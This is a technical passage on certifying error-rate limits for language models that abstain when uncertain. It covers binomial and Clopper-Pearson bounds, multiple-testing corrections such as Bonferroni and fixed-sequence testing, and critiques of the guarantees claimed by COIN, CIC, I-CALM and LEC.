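A theorem's formal statement is a better guide than the abstract to what the guarantee averages over. The table gives the group guarantee in its high-probability form and lists the usual assumptions, though individual proofs may require stronger ones. All four guarantees also treat the model, the score and the labelling rule as fixed.

| Guarantee | What is fixed | What it averages over | What it assumes | If the system accepts nothing |
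|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-probability | The threshold from one calibration set, with a chance of at most delta that it breaks the limit | New questions accepted at that threshold | Calibration and new questions are i.i.d. | Returning no threshold satisfies the guarantee |
| Calibration-averaged | The procedure for choosing a threshold | Calibration sets and new questions, with equal weight for each accepted answer | Exchangeability at least; some proofs need i.i.d. data or a large calibration set | Adds nothing to either expectation; the rate is undefined if the system never accepts |
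| False discovery rate | The selection procedure and the batch size | Calibration sets and batches, with equal weight for each batch | Calibration and batch questions are exchangeable | The batch counts as having no errors |
| Within each group | The groups and one threshold per group, with a chance of at most delta that any of them breaks the limit | New accepted questions within each group | Questions are i.i.d. within each group, and the operator defines the groups beforehand | A group without a threshold has no certificate, and the system declines its questions or applies a broader group's threshold |

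## Bounding the error rate at one fixed threshold

The high-probability guarantee needs an upper bound on R(t) that allows for an unlucky calibration set. In the simplest case, the operator chooses one threshold t before looking at any labels. The operator then counts the m calibration answers accepted at t and the e errors among them, and uses these counts to work out how large R(t) could plausibly be.

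### The number of errors is binomial

Suppose the N calibration questions are i.i.d. and the operator fixed t beforehand. Then, given that the system accepts m answers, the number of errors among them has a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R(t).

Dong and Shinnou prove this by sorting the questions into three categories. Write A for the acceptance rate at t and R for R(t). Each question is independently:

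- declined, with probability 1 − A
- accepted and right, with probability A(1 − R)
- accepted and wrong, with probability AR

The three counts therefore have a multinomial distribution, and the probability of accepting exactly e wrong answers and m − e right ones is

P(e wrong, m − e right) = N! / [e! (m − e)! (N − m)!] × (AR)^e × (A(1 − R))^(m − e) × (1 − A)^(N − m)

The probability of accepting exactly m answers is

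P(m accepted) = N! / [m! (N − m)!] × A^m × (1 − A)^(N − m)

Dividing the first by the second cancels every term in N and A:

P(e wrong | m accepted) = m! / [e! (m − e)!] × R^e × (1 − R)^(m − e)

This is the binomial formula. It does not depend on the acceptance rate, so the operator does not need to know that rate, and the 900 questions declined at t1 in the running example provide no information about R(t1). The number of accepted answers, m, is random, but a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − delta for every value of m also holds with at least that probability overall, as long as the operator sets the bound to 1 when the system accepts nothing.

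The rule for accepting an answer can be more complicated than a single threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies a language model that judges whether another model's answers are right. If the judge is certain enough, it gives its verdict. Otherwise, it searches the web and tries again under a second threshold. The paper shows that the number of errors among accepted verdicts still follows a binomial distribution for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance.

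### When the binomial formula fails

The formula can fail if the operator uses the labels to choose the threshold. Suppose an operator sets the threshold just below the lowest uncertainty score of any wrong calibration answer. The number of accepted errors is then always zero, whereas a binomial count would be zero with probability (1 − R)^m. Less blatant searches, such as trying several thresholds and keeping the loosest that passes, also bias the count downward and need the corrections in the next section.

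Choosing a threshold by rank does less harm. An operator may decide in advance to set the threshold at the score of the 200th most certain calibration answer. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows that if scores have no ties, the number of errors among the 199 answers with strictly lower scores is still binomial, given the 200th answer's score. The operator should leave the 200th answer out of the count and accept only answers with strictly lower scores in use. Counting it requires the extra assumption that answers exactly at a threshold are wrong at least as often as those below it.

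Repeated or related questions break the independence assumption. Suppose a calibration set contains each question in four paraphrases, and the model always gets all four right or all four wrong. If the system accepts 100 answers with no errors, the operator has observed only 25 independent successes. The bound derived below is 3.0% for 100 independent successes but 11.3% for 25. Balaji's data similarly contain two to four sampled solutions to each mathematics problem, so he uses only one solution per problem in each analysis.

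### The Clopper-Pearson bound

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard bound for a binomial proportion in 1934. Let F(e; m, u) be the probability of at most e errors among m answers if the true error rate is u:

F(e; m, u) = sum over j from 0 to e of m! / [j! (m − j)!] × u^j × (1 − u)^(m − j)

This probability falls as u rises, because a higher error rate makes a low count less likely. The operator rules out every rate u for which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability below delta. The bound is the largest rate that remains. If at least one accepted answer is right, it is the value of u that solves

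F(e; m, u) = delta

If all m answers are wrong, the bound is 1.

The bound fails if the true rate R lies above it, and this happens with probability less than delta. When the bound fails, F(e; m, R) must be below delta. Let c be the largest count for which F(c; m, R) is below delta. The bound can fail only if the number of errors e is at most c, which has probability F(c; m, R), and so less than delta. If no such count exists, the bound cannot fail.

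Most software computes the bound as a quantile of a beta distribution:

U = BetaInv(1 − delta; e + 1, m − e)

Here BetaInv(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The two forms agree because the binomial probability can be written as a beta probability. If we draw m numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, the count of numbers below u is binomial. This count is at most e exactly when the (e + 1)th smallest number is at least u, and that number has a beta distribution with parameters e + 1 and m − e.

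An operator who only needs a yes or no can use a p-value instead:

p = F(e; m, alpha)

The p-value, p, is the probability of seeing so few errors at a threshold whose true error rate is exactly alpha. *Available Guardrails* proves that the Clopper-Pearson bound is at most alpha exactly when p is at most delta, so the two tests always agree. The p-value is not the probability that the threshold is unsafe, which also depends on how plausible an unsafe threshold was before the operator saw the data.

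At t1 in the running example, with 100 accepted answers and one error, the calculation is short:

p = 0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 0.0059 + 0.0312 = 0.037

The threshold passes at delta = 5%.

The bound has to be one-sided. By default, statistical software usually reports a two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% in each tail. The upper end of that interval is 5.4% at t1 and 5.04% at t2, so an operator who used it would reject both thresholds, although both pass the one-sided test.

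### The Hoeffding and KL bounds

Two other bounds common in this literature replace the exact binomial probability with simpler expressions that are never smaller. The observed error rate is r = e/m.

The Hoeffding bound has a closed form:

U_H = r + √( ln(1/delta) / (2m) )

The margin depends only on m and delta, so it is the same whether the observed rate is 1% or 50%. It has to be large enough for a true rate of 50%, where error counts vary most. At a true rate of 5%, the variance of a single error indicator is 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum of 0.25.

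The KL bound, also called the Chernoff bound, takes account of the lower variance. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two error rates, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart:

kl(r, u) = r ln(r/u) + (1 − r) ln( (1 − r)/(1 − u) )

The bound is the largest u at or above r for which m × kl(r, u) is at most ln(1/delta).

Clopper-Pearson is never looser than the KL bound. To prove it, take any u above r and compare the probability of j errors under the two rates. The ratio of the probability under u to the probability under r is

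(u/r)^j × ( (1 − u)/(1 − r) )^(m − j)

This ratio grows with j, so for every count up to e it is at most its value at e, which works out as exp(−m × kl(r, u)). Adding up the probabilities of all counts from 0 to e gives

F(e; m, u) ≤ exp(−m × kl(r, u)) × F(e; m, r) ≤ exp(−m × kl(r, u))

If the KL bound rules out a rate u, the right-hand side is smaller than delta at that rate. F(e; m, u) is then smaller than delta too, so Clopper-Pearson also rules out u. With no errors, the KL expression equals (1 − u)^m, and the two bounds are equal.

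The KL bound is never looser than Hoeffding's. By Pinsker's inequality, kl(r, u) is at least 2(u − r)², and replacing the divergence with this lower bound turns the KL bound into Hoeffding's.

### The running example

The table gives all three bounds for each of the five thresholds at delta = 5%, calculated as though the operator had considered only that threshold.

| Threshold | Errors / accepted | Observed rate | Clopper-Pearson | KL | Hoeffding | Exact p-value for a 5% limit |
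|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 / 100 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 13.2% | 0.037 |
| t2 | 4 / 200 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 10.7% | 0.026 |
| t3 | 16 / 400 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 6.9% | 10.1% | 0.21 |
| t4 | 42 / 600 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 0.99 |
| t5 | 200 / 1,000 | 20.0% | 22.2% | 23.2% | 23.9% | Almost 1 |

Thresholds t1 and t2 pass under the Clopper-Pearson bound. Both narrowly fail under the KL bound, and no threshold is close to passing under Hoeffding's. On the same data, the system can therefore answer a fifth of the questions with Clopper-Pearson and none with the other two bounds.

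The observed error rate at t2 is twice that at t1, but the Clopper-Pearson bound at t2 is slightly lower, because the 100 additional answers narrow the uncertainty by more than the three additional errors raise the estimate. With 400 accepted answers, t3 would have passed if it had 12 or fewer errors. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the operator would need about 1,350 accepted answers to pass. At t3's acceptance rate, that means labelling about 3,400 questions.

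Clopper-Pearson is hard to improve on using the counts alone. Balaji points out that, apart from tests that add artificial randomness, no test is more powerful than the binomial test behind it at the same actual false-pass rate. He also compared it with two modern alternatives on 21 combinations of model and score, and neither accepted more answers in any of them. The test is somewhat stricter than it needs to be, because errors come in whole numbers. At m = 100 it passes only with zero or one error, so a threshold with a true error rate of exactly 5% passes 3.7% of the time, although 5% is permitted.

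On the same calibration data, the threshold that Clopper-Pearson selects always accepts at least as many answers as Hoeffding's. The COIN experiments by Wang and colleagues seem to contradict this ordering, because the Hoeffding version generally did better than the Clopper-Pearson version on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. With the model Vicuna-13B and a 25% limit on the error rate, Hoeffding scored 0.92 for the share of right answers retained, and Clopper-Pearson scored 0.79. However, a trial counted as zero whenever the error rate on the test questions exceeded the limit. This happens more often with Clopper-Pearson because it selects thresholds with error rates closer to the limit, so the error rate on a finite test set is more likely to exceed it by chance.

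### The smallest usable sample

Even a perfect record proves little if it is short. With no errors among m accepted answers, the p-value is (1 − alpha)^m, and the threshold passes only if this is at most delta. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − alpha) is negative, gives

m ≥ ln(delta) / ln(1 − alpha)

For a 5% limit and a 5% failure probability, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the system must accept at least 59 calibration answers. For small limits, this minimum is roughly 3/alpha at delta = 5%. Hoeffding's bound would require 600 error-free answers for the same limit.

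The operator has to label questions before knowing which answers the gate will accept, or at least label enough of them to yield m accepted answers. The table shows the error-free minimum divided by each of three acceptance rates, with delta at 5%.

| Error limit | Accepted answers needed with no errors | Accepted answers needed with one error | Labelled questions, 50% accepted | Labelled questions, 20% accepted | Labelled questions, 5% accepted |
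|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 58 | 145 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 118 | 295 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 598 | 1,495 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5,990 | 14,975 | 59,900 |

The last three columns give the number of labels that would yield the minimum number of accepted answers on average. The actual number varies, so an operator who expects to accept 20% of answers needs to label about 355 questions, rather than 295, to have a 95% chance of at least 59 accepted answers.

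Strict error limits often lead to low acceptance rates. Badshah and colleagues tested 32 combinations of answering model, judge and data set, and at a 5% limit the average acceptance rate ranged from 0% to 21%. The low rates were partly due to the size of the calibration set. For one judge on TriviaQA, cutting the set from 1,000 questions to 200 reduced the acceptance rate from 12% to 2%.

Lowering the failure probability, delta, increases the number of answers needed much less than tightening the error limit does, because that number depends on delta only through its logarithm. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) divides a 10% failure probability equally among ten thresholds, so each must pass at 1%. For a 10% error limit, this requires 44 error-free answers, compared with 29 at a failure probability of 5%. The increase still matters when labels are scarce. Balaji had between 67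 and 158 labelled problems per model and divided a 10% failure probability among 20 candidates. For a 5% limit, that required 104 error-free accepted answers, more than the entire calibration set for four of his seven models. With each of his scores, the system accepted less than 0.1% of answers on average.

These minimums assume no errors, and a good system can easily make one. The chance of seeing no errors in 59 accepted answers is 55% if the true error rate is 1%, and 30% if it is 2%. Adding a few more labels may not help, since a 5% limit allows no errors until the system has accepted 93 answers.

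Before paying for labels, an operator can estimate the chance of passing by finding the largest number of errors that would still pass and calculating the probability that the system makes no more than that. For a 10% limit and a true error rate of 5%, *Available Guardrails* finds that an 80% chance of passing takes 179 accepted answers, about six times the minimum needed when none of them are wrong. The number needed depends most on the gap between the true error rate and the limit. When the paper divides the 5% failure probability among fifty groups, each group needs 450 accepted answers if its true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

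## Searching for a threshold with a high-probability guarantee

The bounds in the previous section hold for a single threshold that the operator fixed before seeing any labels. Most operators want to compare several thresholds and keep the loosest one that meets the limit. The choice then depends on the labels, so a bound that fails at most 5% of the time at each fixed threshold can fail more often at the chosen one.

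### Why the loosest passing threshold can be unsafe

Suppose an uncertainty score carries no information, and the true error rate is just above 5% at every threshold. No threshold meets a 5% limit, so a valid procedure with delta set to 5% should return a threshold at most 5% of the time. The operator tests five thresholds, which accept 59, 93, 124, 153 and 181 calibration answers, and applies the Clopper-Pearson test to each at the full 5% significance level.

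| Accepted answers | Most errors that still pass | Chance that this threshold passes | Chance that this threshold or a stricter one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 11.7% |

Each test is valid on its own, but an operator who keeps the loosest threshold that passes ends up with an unsafe one 11.7% of the time, more than twice the tolerated rate. For example, the threshold with 93 answers adds the cases in which exactly one of the first 59 answers is wrong and the next 34 are all correct, which have a probability of 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, or 2.6%.

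Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. The total stays well below 5 × 5% = 25% because the thresholds share most of their answers, so they tend to pass or fail together. But it keeps rising as the operator adds thresholds.

### Binary search with a union bound

The simplest remedy is the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. If an operator runs k tests and allows each a failure probability of delta/k, the total is at most delta. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep k small by using a binary search. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), works as follows:

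1. Sort the N calibration answers by confidence, and set k to log2(N), rounded up. For 1,000 answers, k is 10.
2. Test the threshold in the middle of the remaining range, using the Clopper-Pearson bound with failure probability delta/k.
3. If the bound is below the error limit, continue in the looser half of the range. Otherwise, continue in the stricter half.
4. After k tests, return the last threshold tested, together with its bound.

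The last threshold tested may have failed, so the operator must check the returned bound against the limit and, if the bound is too high, go back to the last threshold that passed.

With this method, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed a top-5 error of 2% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with probability 99.9%. Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses. The system answered almost 60% of the images, a result they called unprecedented in 2017. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they set a 1% error limit and calibrated on about 5,000 images. The system accepted 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

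The published proof has a gap. It applies the bound for a fixed threshold at every step, but only the first threshold is fixed. The result of the first test determines whether the next threshold is stricter or looser. The search can go wrong at each of these two possible thresholds with probability delta/k, so together they may contribute up to 2 × delta/k to the failure probability. Without further assumptions, a union bound has to cover every threshold the search might visit, which can be all N.

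The guarantee holds if the candidates are fixed in advance and R(t) never falls as the threshold loosens. If a safe threshold fails by bad luck, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are also safe. So before an unsafe threshold passes for the first time, every test must have given the correct result. The true error rates alone determine the sequence of thresholds tested up to that point. This sequence contains at most k thresholds, so by the union bound, the probability that an unsafe threshold passes is at most delta.

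In the running example, a binary search over five thresholds needs at most three tests, so each test is allowed a failure probability of 1.67%. The search starts at t3, which fails with a p-value of 0.21. It then tries the stricter thresholds t2 and t1, which also fail, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.037, so the system accepts no answers.

Later summaries can omit the correction. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes SGR as computing a bound at each candidate threshold and returning the largest threshold whose bound meets the target, but leaves out the binary search and the division of delta. Anyone who followed that description using an ordinary 95% bound at each threshold would recreate the problem in the table above.

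### Learn then Test and the Bonferroni correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the search into a standard problem of testing many hypotheses. For selective answering, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fix a finite list of K thresholds without using the calibration data.
2. For each threshold, state the hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning that R(t) is above alpha.
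3. Calculate a p-value for each hypothesis. For right-or-wrong labels, this can be the exact binomial p-value from the previous section.
4. Reject hypotheses using a method that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below delta.
5. Choose any threshold whose hypothesis was rejected.

Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold as safe. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false rejection. Because it covers all the certified thresholds at once, the operator can choose among them using the same data, for instance by taking the loosest.

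The Bonferroni correction is the simplest method for step 4. A threshold passes only if its p-value is at most delta/K, so by the union bound over the K tests, the probability of wrongly passing any threshold is at most delta. This holds however the tests depend on one another and however the error rate changes with the threshold.

With five thresholds and delta at 5%, a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 1%. The smallest p-value in the running example is 0.026, at t2, so no threshold passes and the system accepts no answers. t2 would have passed with three errors instead of four, and t1 would have passed with none. Increasing the calibration set to 1,500 questions, with the same observed rates, would also have let t2 pass, with six errors among 300 accepted answers and a p-value of 0.007.

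With a Bonferroni correction, the required sample size grows slowly with the number of thresholds. For a 5% limit and a 5% failure probability, the smallest error-free sample that can pass is 59 answers for one threshold, 90 for five, 149 for 101 and 194 for 1,000. A large calibration set can easily provide the extra answers, but a small one may not.

### A case in which Bonferroni rejected everything

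Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran into this drawback in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Their system, CovCal, samples 32 solutions to each problem from a language model and groups them by final answer. A second model, the formalizer, translates the four most common answers into Lean statements, which the system then tries to prove.

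CovCal accepts the most common proved answer if three measurements reach their cut-offs: the share of sampled solutions whose answers became well-formed Lean statements, the share whose answers Lean proved, and the proved answer's lead over its strongest unproved rival. It searches a grid of 125 combinations of cut-offs. A Bonferroni correction divides delta equally among them, so when delta is 5%, each combination is tested at 0.04%.

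The team calibrated on 151 problems with a 15% error limit and repeated the experiment on 20 random partitions of the data. With a 7-billion-parameter formalizer, no combination passed the Bonferroni correction on any partition. Even with no errors, a combination must accept at least 49 answers to pass at 0.04%. The system found a proof for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of the 151, so a typical partition had too few answers for any combination to pass.

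Bourigault and colleagues also tried choosing the combination on 76 separate development problems and testing only that one on the calibration set. The calibration labels play no part in the choice, so the test can use the full 5%, and 19 error-free answers are enough to pass. This certified a combination on 12 of the 20 partitions. Switching to a better formalizer, the proof-specialised model Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, helped more. It raised the share of problems with a proof to 79%, and Bonferroni then certified a combination on 17 partitions. The system accepted about 48% of test problems and answered 98% of those correctly.

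A 15% error limit was generous for this task. The most common sampled answer was right on 91% of problems, so a system that answered every problem would have met the limit. The study is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of a large grid than about the value of the gate.

Splitting the data would not help in the running example. If the operator chose a threshold on 500 questions and tested it on the other 500, we would expect t2 to have two errors among 100 accepted answers, which would give a p-value of 0.12.

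### Fixed-sequence testing

The natural order of thresholds offers a cheaper solution. *Learn then Test* also describes fixed-sequence testing, which gives every test the full failure probability but restricts the order:

1. Fix the thresholds and their order without using the calibration data, usually from strict to loose.
2. Test the first threshold at delta.
3. If it passes, test the next one at delta. If it fails, stop.
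4. Use the last threshold that passed, or decline everything if none did.

A threshold is unsafe if its true error rate is above alpha. The first unsafe threshold in the chosen order depends on the population and the order, but not on the calibration data, so it is fixed. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it reaches this one and the test there passes. A valid test at a fixed threshold passes wrongly with probability at most delta, so the procedure certifies an unsafe threshold with probability at most delta.

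The guarantee holds even if the error rate R(t) goes up and down as the threshold loosens. A steady rise helps the operator get further along the sequence, because the safe thresholds then come first. If an early threshold is unsafe while later ones are safe, the procedure will probably stop before it reaches them.

In the running example, t1 passes with a p-value of 0.037, t2 passes with 0.026, and t3 fails with 0.21. The operator uses t2, and the system accepts 200 of the 1,000 answers.

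| Procedure | Failure probability per test | Threshold chosen | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest pass, no correction | 5% | t2 | 200, without a valid guarantee |
| Binary search, three tests | 1.67% | None | 0 |
| Bonferroni, five thresholds | 1% | None | 0 |
| Fixed sequence from t1 | 5% | t2 | 200 |
| Fixed sequences from t1 and from t2 | 2.5% | None | 0 |

The uncorrected search and the fixed sequence select the same threshold here because no threshold passes after one fails. Only the fixed sequence has a guarantee, because the two could select different thresholds on other calibration data.

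The last row shows a variant with several starting points. The operator chooses L starting thresholds in advance, runs a separate sequence of tests from each at level delta/L, and keeps the loosest threshold certified in any sequence. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend this when the operator cannot tell where the safest thresholds lie. With two starts, each test in the example must pass at the 2.5% level, and t2 narrowly fails.

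Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing are both special cases of a more general method in the same paper, sequential graphical testing. The operator decides in advance how to divide delta among the thresholds, in any proportions, and how to reallocate a threshold's share to others if it passes. Fixed-sequence testing puts all of delta on the first threshold and moves it to the next each time a threshold passes. In the running example, an operator who had put 3% on t2 and 2% on t1, with the share of whichever passed moving to the other, would have certified both. Choosing those proportions after seeing the p-values would invalidate the guarantee.

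### Two versions of COIN's rule

COIN, the method for single answers by Wang and colleagues, computes a Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding bound at each threshold without dividing delta. Its paper gives two rules for choosing among the thresholds. Equation 14 defines the chosen threshold as

T = the largest t such that the bound is at most alpha at every t' ≤ t

Under this rule, a threshold qualifies only if every stricter threshold also passes. The rule in the implementation section is instead to take the largest threshold whose own bound is at most alpha, even if some stricter thresholds fail. The abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026 also describes selecting "the largest threshold that ensures FDR control".

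With a small change to the running example, the two rules select different thresholds. Suppose t4 had 20 errors among its 600 answers instead of 42. Its p-value would then be about 0.03, so t1, t2 and t4 would pass and t3 would fail. Equation 14 would select t2 and accept 200 answers, while the implementation rule would select t4 and accept 600.

Equation 14 is fixed-sequence testing, so it is valid once the operator fixes a starting point. The operator does not need to limit the search to a short list of thresholds. The error count changes only at calibration scores, so the operator can check every calibration score above the start and stop at the first failure. Let t* be the point above the start where the true error rate first rises above alpha, or the start itself if it is already unsafe. The search can select an unsafe threshold only if it passes at t*. Because t* is fixed by the population,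 the chance of selecting an unsafe threshold is at most delta.

Without a starting point, Equation 14 would never accept anything. The strictest thresholds accept few answers, and under a 5% limit no threshold can pass unless it accepts at least 59 answers. If the running example had a stricter threshold that accepted 50 answers with no errors, its p-value would be 0.077, so a sequence that began there would stop immediately and accept nothing.

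The starting threshold should therefore be loose enough that it is very likely to pass if the score is good. The operator can choose it using a separate pilot set, but not by checking which thresholds pass on the calibration set. Even t1 is a risky start. If its true error rate is 1%, the same as its observed rate, there is a 26% chance that 100 accepted answers from a fresh calibration set would include two or more errors, and the sequence would then stop before reaching t2.

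The proof does not cover the implementation rule, because the rule continues testing after a failure. A later unsafe threshold can then pass even if the first unsafe one failed, so each unsafe threshold adds another chance of a mistake. A non-decreasing error rate R(t) does not fix this, although the paper argues that R(t) is typically non-decreasing and that its construction therefore avoids a Bonferroni correction. In the table at the start of this section, the true error rate is the same at every threshold, and so is non-decreasing. Stopping at the first failure selects an unsafe threshold 4.8% of the time, while keeping the loosest threshold that passes does so 11.7% of the time.

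The excess depends on how many thresholds have true error rates just above the limit. If the error rate rises steeply past the limit, looser thresholds have almost no chance of passing, and the two rules will nearly always agree. The excess is larger when the error rate changes little near the limit, as may happen with a weak score.

### COIN's experiments

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on 10,956 questions from CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 2,000 from TriviaQA, using five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For CommonsenseQA, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. For TriviaQA, it was the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers, and an answer counted as correct if its similarity to the reference was above 0.7. They randomly split each data set in half 100 times, calibrated on one half with delta at 5%,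 and tested on the other.

The average error rate among accepted test answers stayed below the limit with both bounds. It was closer to the limit with Clopper-Pearson, as expected, since that bound is tighter. The average also stayed below the limit when only a tenth of the data was used for calibration. These averages do not show how often the chosen threshold let the error rate exceed the limit, which is what the high-probability guarantee restricts.

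The experiments measure "power", the share of correct answers that the system accepts. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, COIN's Clopper-Pearson version had a power of 0.85 at a 15% limit, 0.36 higher than Conformal Alignment, an earlier method that selects answers from a batch. Power reached 1 at a 19% limit, but that limit probably required no abstention, because Dong and Shinnou measured an overall error rate of 16.8% for the same model and data set.

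Clopper-Pearson scored lower than Hoeffding for Vicuna-13B (0.79 against 0.92) because splits over the limit count as zero. At least 13 of its 100 splits must have been over the limit. Its threshold never accepts fewer answers than Hoeffding's, so without the zeros its average would be at least 0.92. The zeros therefore lowered the average by at least 0.13, and each one can lower it by at most 0.01.

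That number is consistent with the guarantee holding. If a threshold only just passes, its calibration error rate is about 1.64 standard errors below the limit. The difference between that rate and the error rate on an equally large test half has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, so the test rate exceeds the limit about 12% of the time through sampling alone.

Dong and Shinnou compared the same two bounds on the same data sets without zeroing any splits. They measured the share of all test questions accepted, which was at least as high with Clopper-Pearson as with Hoeffding in every combination they reported. Reporting the acceptance rate and the number of splits over the limit separately would have avoided the confusion in COIN's experiments.

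### The corrections in I-CALM and CIC

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies prompts that encourage a model to abstain, but it also calibrates a threshold on the model's stated confidence. The candidate thresholds are uncertainty values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, fixed before calibration. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% failure probability equally among these 101 thresholds, leaving about 0.05% for each. An alternative version tests the thresholds in fixed sequences from ten starting points, with 0.5% for each sequence.

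Zong and colleagues compared the two on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. They used GPT-5 mini and set aside a fifth of the data for calibration. The table shows the share of the remaining questions that the system answered under a 20% limit.

| Prompt | Bonferroni, 101 thresholds | Fixed sequences, ten starts |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones | 20% | 23% |
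| Also announces a reward for abstaining | 25% | 27% |
| Also adds principles about truthfulness and evidence | 16% | 0% |

The error rate among accepted answers was below the limit wherever the system accepted anything. The last row shows the weakness of fixed sequences. Bonferroni certified a threshold at an uncertainty of 0.06. That threshold would easily have passed at 0.5%, so every sequence must have either stopped before reaching it or started after it. Bonferroni can find an isolated safe region because it tests every threshold regardless of the results at the others.

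At a 10% limit, both methods rejected every answer for all three prompts. Zong and colleagues attribute the Bonferroni result to the small share of data used for calibration and to the correction. The sequences allow each test ten times the failure probability that Bonferroni does and still yielded no usable threshold, so the correction may not be the only cause.

The theorem for CIC, Dong and Shinnou's abstention framework, is sound, but their pseudocode implements a different algorithm. The theorem requires a grid of K thresholds fixed in advance, tests each at level delta/K (a Bonferroni correction), and selects the loosest threshold that passes. Dong and Shinnou then say that their implementation uses "fixed-sequence testing" with the full delta because the error rate is nearly monotonic. However, the pseudocode examines every calibration score from lowest to highest, updates the chosen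 threshold whenever one passes, and does not stop at a failure. This is an uncorrected search for the loosest passing threshold, so neither the theorem nor the proof of fixed-sequence testing covers it.

The pseudocode would need a starting point fixed in advance as well as a stopping rule, because it currently starts at the single most certain answer, where the bound cannot pass. The paper notes that the exact guarantee is most straightforward for a grid specified in advance, and that scanning every calibration score requires an additional split or a correction.

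| Rule | Candidate thresholds | Failure probability per test | After a failure | Covered by a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN, Equation 14 | All thresholds | delta | Stops | Yes, with a start fixed in advance |
| COIN, implementation | All thresholds | delta | Continues | No |
| I-CALM, Bonferroni | Fixed grid of 101 | delta/101 | Continues | Yes |
| I-CALM, fixed sequences | Fixed grid of 101, ten starts | delta/10 | Stops that sequence | Yes |
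| CIC, theorem | Fixed grid of K | delta/K | Continues | Yes |
| CIC, pseudocode | All calibration scores | delta | Continues | No |

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven language models, again with 100 random splits per data set. The average test error rate was below the limit in nearly all cases. For example, with Clopper-Pearson and a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 57% of questions, with an average error rate of 4.3%.

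For Vicuna-13B under the same limit, no threshold passed on 86 of the 100 splits. On the other 14, the error rate among accepted test answers averaged 5.5%. If most of those 14 thresholds had true error rates above the limit, the procedure failed more often than the 5% it allows. It is unclear whether they did, because all the splits reuse the same questions and the system accepted only about 4% of them, which makes each test error rate imprecise.

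## Calibrating for an error rate that holds on average

The valid searches in the previous section accept at most 200 of the 1,000 answers in the running example, although t3 accepts 400 with an observed error rate of only 4%. The operator gives up the extra answers to protect against an unlucky calibration set. The calibration-averaged guarantee lets good calibration sets offset bad ones, so it should permit looser thresholds. LEC is designed to provide this guarantee and accepts more answers, but its theorem is false as stated. The methods meant to repair it either lose much of the gain in accepted answers or lack a finite-sample guarantee.

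### The linear constraint

Let S be 1 if the system accepts the answer to a new question and 0 otherwise. Let Z be 1 if the system accepts the answer and the answer is wrong. Both depend on the chosen threshold, which varies from one calibration set to the next. The guarantee is that E[Z]/E[S] is at most alpha. If the system ever accepts anything, E[S] is positive, and multiplying both sides by it gives an equivalent condition without a ratio:

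E[ Z − alpha × S ] ≤ 0

The expression in brackets is the linear loss of one question. It is 0 for a declined question, −alpha for an accepted right answer and 1 − alpha for an accepted wrong one. With a 5% limit, 19 accepted right answers offset one accepted wrong answer.

The same algebra gives the size of any violation:

calibration-averaged rate = alpha + E[linear loss] / E[S]

If the expected linear loss is 0.001, a system that answers every question exceeds its error-rate limit by 0.1 percentage points, while a system that answers only 5% of questions exceeds it by 2 points. Small errors in a proof or an estimate therefore matter most when the system abstains often.

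### LEC's rule

The LEC paper by Wang and colleagues replaces the expectation with a sum over the calibration set:

1. Sort the calibration answers from most to least certain.
2. At each score, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate errors − alpha × accepted answers.
3. Choose the loosest threshold at which the result is at most −1. If there is none, decline everything.

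The −1 makes room for the new question, whose linear loss can be at most 1 − alpha.

| Threshold | Accepted answers | Errors | 5% of accepted answers | Sum | At most −1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 100 | 1 | 5 | −4 | Yes |
| t2 | 200 | 4 | 10 | −6 | Yes |
| t3 | 400 | 16 | 20 | −4 | Yes |
| t4 | 600 | 42 | 30 | +12 | No |
| t5 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | +150 | No |

The rule selects t3 and accepts 400 answers, twice as many as fixed-sequence testing does. An operator who could place the threshold at any calibration score would accept about 440 answers, if the errors between t3 and t4 are evenly spaced.

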